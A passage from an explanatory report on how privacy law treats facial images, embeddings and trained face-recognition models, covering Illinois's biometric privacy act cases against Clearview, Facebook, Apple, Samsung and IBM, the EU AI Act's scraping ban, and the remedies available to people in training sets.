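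The court did not object to the stake itself or to the lack of limits on Clearview's business. The objectors argued that the deal would make victims shareholders who profit from further searches. Hamilton replied that they had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated, and that legislatures should weigh the dangers of face search against its use in solving crimes. The case now returns to the lower court, where the parties may negotiate again.

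### Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, covers the collection, possession, disclosure and sale of fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand or face. A company must first tell people in writing what it is collecting and why, and get a written release. The act matters more than most privacy laws because people can sue under it without waiting for a regulator. A court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal costs, and can order the company to change what it does.

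A 2024 amendment to Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) limited damages to one recovery per person, instead of one for every scan. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that an appeals court ruled in April 2026 that the limit also applies to cases that were pending when the amendment passed. An employee whose face was scanned 500 times by a time clock could previously have claimed $500,000 for negligence, and can now claim $1,000.

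The sums can exceed what a company has. Clearview's $51.75 million would be enough to pay $1,000 each to 51,750 people, but the state has more than 12 million residents. Larger companies have paid more, including $650 million by Facebook, $100 million by Google and $92 million by TikTok.

Most of these suits are about face templates. Facebook made them from users' photos to suggest whom to tag. In November 2021 it announced that it would delete the templates of more than a billion people, but it kept DeepFace, the model that had produced them.

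Recent cases depend on who possesses a face template stored on a customer's phone. Apple's Photos app reduces each face to 128 numbers, and on 30 September 2026 a judge refused to end a suit over them. Rijo (2026), in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*, reports that the judge considered data in Apple's cloud to be in Apple's possession even when encrypted. Samsung won a similar case because its users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. A developer that downloads photographs and scans them on its own computers would find it hard to use Samsung's defence.

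### The suits over Diversity in Faces

The cases under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act that come closest to addressing training data concern Diversity in Faces, IBM's collection of Flickr photos with measurements of each face. In 2020 Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, two Illinois residents whose pictures were in the collection, sued IBM and several companies that had obtained copies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

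IBM argued in its defence that the act excludes photographs from its definition of a biometric identifier. In September 2020 a federal judge in Chicago let claims against IBM go ahead because the complaint was about the face measurements it had extracted from the photographs. A company therefore cannot assume that the exclusion lets it freely scan faces in photographs.

In October 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for Microsoft and Amazon because Illinois's biometric privacy act applies only to events that happen mainly in Illinois, and the companies' researchers had downloaded the face images elsewhere. The act may therefore not protect an Illinois resident whose face is in a training set from the company that used it.

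Neither ruling decided whether a trained model itself contains biometric identifiers. As under EU law, the argument that it does is stronger for a classification head than for a backbone. A plaintiff would probably have a stronger claim about training, when the software computes an embedding of every photograph, than about the trained weights.

### The EU ban on untargeted scraping

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has banned selling or using AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" by untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security camera footage. Clearview built its database by this kind of scraping. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

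Training sets mostly fall outside the ban. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published the same month, exclude databases not used to recognise people, such as collections of faces for training or testing models where the people are not identified. They also exclude scraping faces to train a generator of fictitious people, an exclusion that would cover most of the generators used to make synthetic training data.

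The phrase about people not being identified is open to dispute. Anyone with a face recognition model could turn a named collection such as MS-Celeb-1M into a searchable gallery in an afternoon. The Commission considers it enough that a database can be used for face recognition, even if that is not its only purpose. A regulator could therefore argue that a named training set is covered, though a developer would answer that it used the set only for training.

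The ban might not cover the way WebFace260M was collected. The dataset started from a list of four million names, and a search for named people is arguably targeted, although no ordinary investigation has a list that long. The ban also applies to the AI system that gathers the faces, so it does not cover a developer who downloads an old collection from a file-sharing site, or a model trained on that collection. The guidelines on the ban do not bind the courts, which have yet to interpret the article.

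### Which remedies reached the weights

| Case | People concerned | Photographs | Embeddings | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | App users who were also training identities | Delete, for deactivated accounts | Delete, unless the user consents | Delete |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Shoppers in a gallery | Delete | Delete | Delete if derived from the photos |
| Clearview, French and Italian orders | People in a searchable database | Delete, for people in that country | Delete, for people in that country | Not covered |
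| Clearview, ACLU settlement, 2022 | The same | Kept, with access restricted | Kept, with access restricted | Kept |
| Clearview, class settlement, vacated 2026 | The same | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Facebook's own decision, 2021 | People in users' photos | Kept | Deleted | Kept |

The orders that applied to models came from an agency that enforces rules on unfair and deceptive business, against companies that had mistreated their own customers. None depended on evidence that a model had memorised a face. The agency can therefore seek such orders without using the tests for memorisation that researchers have developed, but the cases don't show how much a model retains. This approach also leaves out most people whose faces are in training data, because a developer that collects strangers' photographs from the web has usually made them no promises.

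### What a person in a training set can do

In the EU, the actor can ask any organisation that holds the collection for a copy of her data, and it normally has a month to answer. She can then object to its use or ask for erasure. If the collection lists people by number, the organisation may reply that it cannot tell which folder is hers, and she would have to send a photograph so that it can find her data. A university may also rely on the exceptions for scientific research.

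If an organisation refuses a person's request about her data, she can complain to her national data protection authority for free or go to court, where she would need to show damage to get compensation. Her rights over a model depend on whether its weights are personal data about her. The authority has broader powers. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepted that a regulator can order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model if lesser measures are not enough. Clearview's unpaid fines suggest that such an order would work best against a developer with an office in Europe.

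In the UK she has nearly the same rights and can complain to the Information Commission, which replaced the regulator that fined Clearview. How much that helps against a foreign developer may depend on how the Court of Appeal rules. A company that only trains a model can argue more convincingly than Clearview that it is not monitoring anyone's behaviour.

An Illinois resident can sue directly and, since a 2019 state supreme court ruling, need not show any harm beyond the violation itself. They must show that the company scanned their face and that the relevant events took place mainly in Illinois. They could win money and possibly an order to delete the scan, but no court is known to have used the act to make a company destroy a face recognition model. The time limit is five years, so a person who discovers today that a company scanned their Flickr photos in 2019 may already be too late to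 sue.
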